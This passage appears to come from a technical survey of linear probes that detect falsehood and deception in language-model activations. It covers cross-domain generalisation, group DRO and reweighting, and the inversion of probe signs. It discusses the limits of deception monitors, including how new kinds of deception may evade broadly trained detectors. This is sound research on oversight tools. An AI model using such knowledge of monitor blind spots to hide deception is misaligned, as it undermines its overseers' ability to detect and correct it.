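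Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. They then removed this probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on all the domains, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across domains. After they removed the shared directions, new probes trained on single domains could still detect falsehoods in their own domain but scored close to chance in others.

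The experiment shows that a common direction exists, but because every test domain was also a training domain, it doesn't show whether a probe can find that direction without labels from the domain where it is needed. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) held out whole tasks in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, trained probes on 41 of them, and tested on the other eight, which covered closed-book questions, summaries and sentence completion. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) in LLaMA2-7b-chat.

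| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets | 69.2% | 70.5% |

These are average accuracies on the eight unseen datasets. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is often used to train truth probes. The probes trained on it alone scored close to chance on average and were not inverted, so the experiment shows more about correcting unrelated directions than opposite ones. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%.

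The number of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. In a simple model that may explain this, each dataset's class difference is the sum of a shared component of length g and a dataset-specific component of length p in a random direction. Averaging over K datasets leaves the shared component intact and shrinks the specific one to about p/√K. If p is twice g, the specific component is twice as long as the shared one with one dataset, and about a third as long with 41. Extra examples from the same dataset make the estimate of its class difference more precise, but they don't shrink the specific component.

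Azizian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained a probe on six of their seven tasks and tested it on the seventh, where it performed much worse than a probe trained on that task. They then searched for the best weighted combination of the six individual probes' directions, using labels from the seventh task to choose the weights. This also fell short, so the direction they needed lay partly outside the span of the other six. A more complex classifier, with a gate that sends each input to one or more of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. A joint probe came close to a specialised one only when its training data included the seventh task.

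The two sets of results are compatible, although Azizian's tests covered six tasks, far fewer than Liu's 41 datasets, and used answers the model had generated itself, while Liu's datasets mostly supplied the answers. Liu's logistic probe reached 79.1% when its training data included every test dataset, about ten points more than when it did not. Broad training lifts a probe well above chance on new tasks, but it doesn't replace labelled examples from the task itself.

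Choosing a cautious threshold is also a poor substitute. Azizian and colleagues tried to limit false alarms (wrong answers that the probe accepts as correct) to at most 30% on an unseen task. Plain probes averaged 34% false alarms and recognised 52% of correct answers. The strictest method lowered false alarms to 9% but recognised only 24% of correct answers.

### Balancing, reweighting and group robust optimisation

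If the researcher knows which attribute causes the problem and has some minority examples, several standard methods keep the majority subgroup from determining the probe's direction. All of them are meant to improve worst-group accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A group here is a combination of a label and an attribute, so labeling statements as true or false and dividing them into affirmative and negated gives four groups.

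Subsampling randomly deletes examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. A training set with 450 true and 450 false affirmative statements, and 50 true and 50 false negated ones, shrinks from 1,000 statements to 200. Reweighting keeps all the data and gives each group the same total weight. For a difference-in-means probe, both methods estimate the same direction, but reweighting does so with less noise.

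For classifiers that can fit their training data perfectly, subsampling is safer than reweighting, because the example weights stop mattering once the model classifies every training example correctly. Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing a model's size raised worst-group error with reweighting and lowered it with subsampling. On the task of recognising blond hair, a large model trained on subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small model trained with reweighting, although their average errors were almost identical.

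Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give an example close to probing. They fitted a logistic regression to 1,200 noise coordinates, one true signal, and a cue that usually agreed with the label and had four times the signal's scale. The model relied on the cue under ordinary training but used the true signal with subsampling. Reweighting also made it use the true signal, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

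Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, doesn't fix the weights in advance. It minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over w and b: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto et al., 2019) introduced a practical algorithm for this. It keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it raises a group's weight in proportion to the exponential of its loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the model using the new weights.

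Group DRO needs regularisation, because a model with no training errors can't improve on one group by accepting more errors on another. When models were trained to convergence with the usual settings, worst-group accuracy on the hair task was 41.1% for both group DRO and ordinary training. With early stopping, it was 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ordinary training. On photographs of birds, the figures were 86.0% and 6.7%. Average accuracy was one to three points lower with group DRO.

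For a linear probe, group DRO is closely related to reweighting. The 2019 paper proves that when the loss is convex, as it is for logistic regression, training on some fixed mixture of the groups gives the same solution. Group DRO finds that mixture, which need not be an equal one. This helps when the minority's class difference is much shorter than the majority's, because even equal shares can then leave the probe's predictions inverted on the minority.

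Convexity also gives a guarantee that the paper does not state. It applies when the groups are the two subgroups and each has balanced labels. A probe with all weights at zero has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every example. Unless the two class differences point in exactly opposite directions, some small step away from zero lowers the loss in both subgroups, so the solution has a loss below log 2 in each. The average loss in a subgroup with class difference δ is at least log(1 + e^(−w·δ/2)), which is below log 2 only if w·δ is positive. Group DRO therefore cannot invert either subgroup in the training data, though memorisation can still lead to inversion on new data.

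Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks, two of images and two of text:

| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the misleading cue is words such as "no" and "never". It scored 78.0% there, against 69.6% for reweighting. On the other three benchmarks, the methods scored about the same, and subsampling was by far the fastest. These experiments, like those from 2019, used fine-tuned image networks and a fine-tuned BERT, an early language model. The results show which methods are worth trying on a probe, but not how much accuracy a probe on a current model's activations would gain.

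### Where these repairs fail

All three methods assume that someone has identified the right groups. Just Train Twice, which Idrissi and colleagues tested, is designed to work without known groups. It trains a model briefly, treats the examples the model gets wrong as the minority, and retrains with those examples repeated many times. Its average worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, barely better than ordinary training. Even that figure depended on using a validation set with known groups to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When the researchers used average accuracy to make these choices instead, every method lost at least ten points. Subgroup labels for a small validation set may therefore be more useful than labels for the whole training set.

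A minority that is missing from the training data is harder to correct for, because there are no examples to reweight and group DRO protects only against mixtures of the groups it was trained on. Missing examples of negation are easy to write, but it may not be possible to write examples of a kind of deception that no one has yet observed. In that case, broad training is the best available option.

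The repairs also require a shared component. In the two-coordinate example, a balanced probe has an AUROC of 0.76 in both subgroups when g equals the standard deviation of the noise, but only 0.56 when g is a fifth of that. If g is zero, any direction that ranks one subgroup correctly ranks the other backwards, so no linear probe can score above 0.5 in both. Moving to another layer may then help more than any change to the data, as it did for negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

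Finally, removing the reversing component lowers accuracy on the majority, by 18 points in the worked example. The measured loss can be much smaller. In the 2019 experiments on birds, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%, while the best group DRO model gave 93.5% and 91.4%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the minority will occur in use and how much errors on it matter.

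### Why negating the scores is not a general repair

Negating the scores of an inverted probe repairs it, and finding the right sign often takes few labels. If the AUROC is 0.2, a researcher who draws five random pairs of one true and one false statement, and picks the sign that scores the true statement higher in most of them, will be right 94% of the time. Eleven pairs raise this to about 99%. If the AUROC is 0.45, reaching 99% takes more than 500 pairs, and correcting the sign only raises the AUROC to 0.55.

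Detecting the inversion requires labels from the new data. If half of the new statements are true and the two classes' scores are mirror images of each other, the unlabelled scores look the same whether or not the probe is inverted. The training data can't be used to detect the inversion either, because the probe's original sign is correct there. With enough labels to learn more than a sign, it is usually better to retrain the probe.

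When a test set contains both subgroups, no single sign for the probe's scores is correct for both. For example, the probe classified 95% of 900 affirmative statements correctly but only 20% of 100 negated ones. Negating its scores, with the threshold at zero, raises accuracy on the negated statements to 80% but lowers overall accuracy from 87.5% to 12.5%.

The sign would have to depend on the subgroup. This is feasible for negation, since a second classifier could label each statement as affirmative or negated and select a direction accordingly. Bürger and colleagues considered such a scheme but preferred the general direction, because the model doesn't represent every statement as affirmative or negated. The exception they found was number comparisons. A subgroup-dependent sign is harder to implement for a deception monitor, which would have to identify the kind of deception before it could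 detect whether there was any.
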